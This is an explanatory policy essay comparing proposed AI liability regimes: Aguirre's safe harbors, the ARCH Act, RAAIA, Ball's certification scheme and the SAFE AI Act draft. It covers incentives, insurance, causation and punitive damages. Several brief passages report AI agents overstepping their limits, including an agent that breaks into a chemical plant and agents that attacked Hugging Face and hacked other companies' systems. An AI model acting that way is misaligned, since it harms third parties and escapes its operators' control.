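Aguirre ties liability to autonomy, generality and intelligence. The appendix to Keep the Future Human treats creating or operating an advanced system with all three as abnormally dangerous, so those responsible face strict, joint and several liability for any harm the system does. Executives and board members are personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

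Writing "abnormally dangerous" into a statute helps because a court might not reach that conclusion by itself. American courts consider, among other things, whether an activity is in common use. Huge numbers of people use chatbots but only a few companies train frontier models, so the answer would depend on which activity the judge considered.

A developer returns to ordinary, fault-based liability if its system fits any of these safe harbors:

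- **Weak:** it performs below expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification.
- **Small:** its compute stays under a limit at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps.
- **Safe:** its developer can prove that it is safe and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

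To claim a harbor, the developer submits a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. For the compute harbor, credible estimates of training compute and running speed are enough.

The harbors don't match Aguirre's tiers. A coding agent trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and strong in all three properties would be in RT-3, but it could still qualify for the compute harbor, and victims would then have to prove negligence. The program that only designs viruses is narrow, so its developer could claim a harbor too. Aguirre could close both gaps by denying the narrow and small harbors to any system with a listed dangerous ability.

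The Future of Life Institute had earlier proposed a more gradual scale for the European Union. Fernandez (2023) recommended strict liability for general-purpose AI and, for other high-risk AI, fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof, meaning the company must show it was not at fault. This rule would suit the virus program much better than ordinary negligence.

### How liability steers design

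Aguirre expects the safe harbors to encourage "more limited and controllable systems". For example, suppose a company can build either an agent that works by itself, with a 3% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, or a passive version that asks a person to approve each step, with a 0.3% chance. The passive version is less useful and earns less. Suppose also that victims who have to prove negligence recover a tenth of their losses on average.

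| Design | Yearly profit before accidents | Expected harm | Profit after damages, negligence | Profit after damages, Aguirre's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | $500 million | $300 million | $470 million | $200 million |
| Passive | $350 million | $30 million | $347 million | $347 million |

The company builds the autonomous agent under negligence but the passive one under Aguirre's rules, even though the autonomous agent is not banned. It would switch back if the autonomous agent could earn more than $647 million before accident costs. The advantage of liability over a ban is that it leaves the company this option.

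Opponents say strict liability would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This is true only if the developer can charge for most of the good. Suppose a medical model produces $1 billion in benefits and $200 million in harm, but competition keeps its developer's profit before damages to $150 million. Strict liability would make the developer withdraw the model, even though it benefits the public overall.

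### A bill for catastrophes only

Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, has since turned the idea into bill text for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act. It covers developers that have done a training run above 10^26 FLOP and makes them strictly liable only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months, so 100 separate accidents caused by one model, each killing one person, could count as a catastrophe.

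The $200 million leak might not meet any of these thresholds. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would still let victims sue over a defective model as they would over a defective car, because it would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

The ARCH Act would make every frontier developer that contributed to a model jointly liable, including the maker of a base model that another frontier developer fine-tuned. It would exempt independent businesses that build products on the model, such as a software firm, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The act would also void contracts that make these businesses cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute says developers routinely use such contracts to shift liability to firms that have little ability to test the model.

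The clause on open weights may have the opposite of its intended effect. The general rule covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, while the special rule for published weights covers harm that is "reasonably foreseeable" and occurs within five years of release. If a court read the special rule as a limit, open developers, unlike closed developers, would not be liable for harm that occurs more than five years after release, even though nobody can recall an open model. RAAIA gives open developers no such advantage.

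### Harm greater than a company can pay

The steering example assumed that the company could pay $10 billion. If it had only $2 billion, it would go bankrupt after an accident, and its expected bill would fall to 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. The autonomous agent would earn $440 million after expected damages, so the company would build it after all. Strict liability therefore works worst for poorly funded developers and for the largest accidents. Personal liability adds some pressure because the company's bankruptcy doesn't protect its directors. But no director has $10 billion either, and the rule applies only to serious misconduct.

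The usual answer is mandatory insurance, which RAAIA's agency could require as a permit condition. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $300 million a year for the autonomous agent, which would make the passive design more profitable again. Covering only $2 billion would leave the incentive as weak as before. Insurance also can't replace liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group whose draft report suggested that it could. A company that victims can't successfully sue has little to insure against.

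The bigger doubt is whether insurers will sell the cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 3% of the cost of the accident in the example. A month later it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers base prices on past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. They also depend on most of their clients not having accidents at once, but one faulty model could injure the customers of thousands of companies on the same day.

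The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act. American reactor owners buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining harm. A similar fund for frontier developers would give each of them a reason to watch the others' safety. It would also cap what they owe, which would weaken their incentive to prevent the accidents that the advocates fear most.

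### Proving what the model did

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove causation. In the chemical accident, records of the agent's actions would probably establish it. Causation would be much harder to prove in a biological attack. Suppose the attacker used two AI models, a textbook and advice from a former colleague. The victims would have to show that a particular model made a difference, and the developer would reply that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. If the attacker ran an open model at home, there might be no records.

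None of the drafts does much to make causation easier to prove. The ARCH Act excludes developers whose contribution was too remote for any reasonable jury to call it a cause, and leaves the other cases to juries. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was stronger. It would have let courts sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, but the Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. An American bill could require developers to keep records of what their AI agents do, and presume causation against any developer that didn't.

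### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

The threat of damages can't deter a company from causing a disaster that no court or plaintiff would survive. If an AI system killed everyone, its developer would pay nothing, so that outcome adds nothing to the developer's expected costs.

Weil has proposed using punitive damages to fill this gap. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was also running a risk too large to insure, the court would add damages for that risk, even without proof of malice. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $10 million a year. It also has a 1% chance each year of a warning accident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the larger risk, the court would have to add $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion to the damages for each warning accident.

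The logic is sound, but American courts would probably not allow an award of 20 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. A jury also could not tell whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million or one in a thousand, a difference that would change the award a thousandfold. A catastrophe may also happen without an earlier accident to warn of it.

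Aguirre's regime has a more direct remedy. Legislation would specify when a court could order a developer to stop work on a system with a high risk of public harm. The order would come before the harm occurred, but the judge would have to assess the same evidence as a licensing agency, probably with less technical help.

### Liability alongside permits

The threat of lawsuits might lead companies to learn less about their own models. Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. He concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed.

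The objection is strongest for negligence and punitive damages, which can depend on what a company knew. Under strict liability, a developer that avoids testing still pays for any accident it causes, and is more likely to cause one. But RAAIA combines strict liability with punitive damages, so an internal report of a dangerous test result could still expose the developer to large punitive damages. Congress could reduce the problem by barring courts from using test results to justify punitive damages if the company promptly reported the results and acted on them.

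Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead use protection from liability as a reward. Developers that chose to be certified by government-authorized private bodies would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but if a certifier missed a serious flaw, the victims of misuse would bear the loss without having had a say in the bargain. Weil and Arnold's comments would let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

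### The SAFE AI Act draft

Congress is now considering a rule for these third parties. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a regime they call ambitious. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, had reported in October that a separate draft by Rep. Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

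The chemical accident fits the SAFE AI rule well, since neither company wanted the agent to break into the plant and the neighbors had no connection to either one. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July also fits well. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, mentioned models that "hack other companies' systems" when she released the outline.

It is less certain whether the rule covers deliberate misuse. If a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. If only the developer's intention counts, the rule covers nearly all misuse and is close to the reverse of Ball's proposal. If the user's intention also counts, the rule covers only models that act against everyone's wishes. The final text should also specify whether a developer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care, because that determines whether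 the liability is strict.

| Proposal | Basis of liability | Systems or developers covered | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | Strict, except for bona fide error | AI developers, with no tier mentioned | Not specified in Mowshowitz's summary |
| RAIA | A standard of care | Developers above the $1 billion line | AI-related damages |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Strict, with safe harbors | Systems strong in all three properties | Any |
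| ARCH Act | Strict | Developers with a training run above 10^26 FLOP | Catastrophes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Liability for unintended actions | Developers | Harm to third parties |

The sponsors describe their proposal as a floor for state law, so a state could add the ARCH Act's stricter rule for catastrophes. The federal rule could also influence how developers design AI systems, much as Aguirre's does, without defining autonomy, generality or intelligence. An agent with access to other companies' networks can take far more actions against others than a model that only answers questions, so the agent's developer would face most of the risk.
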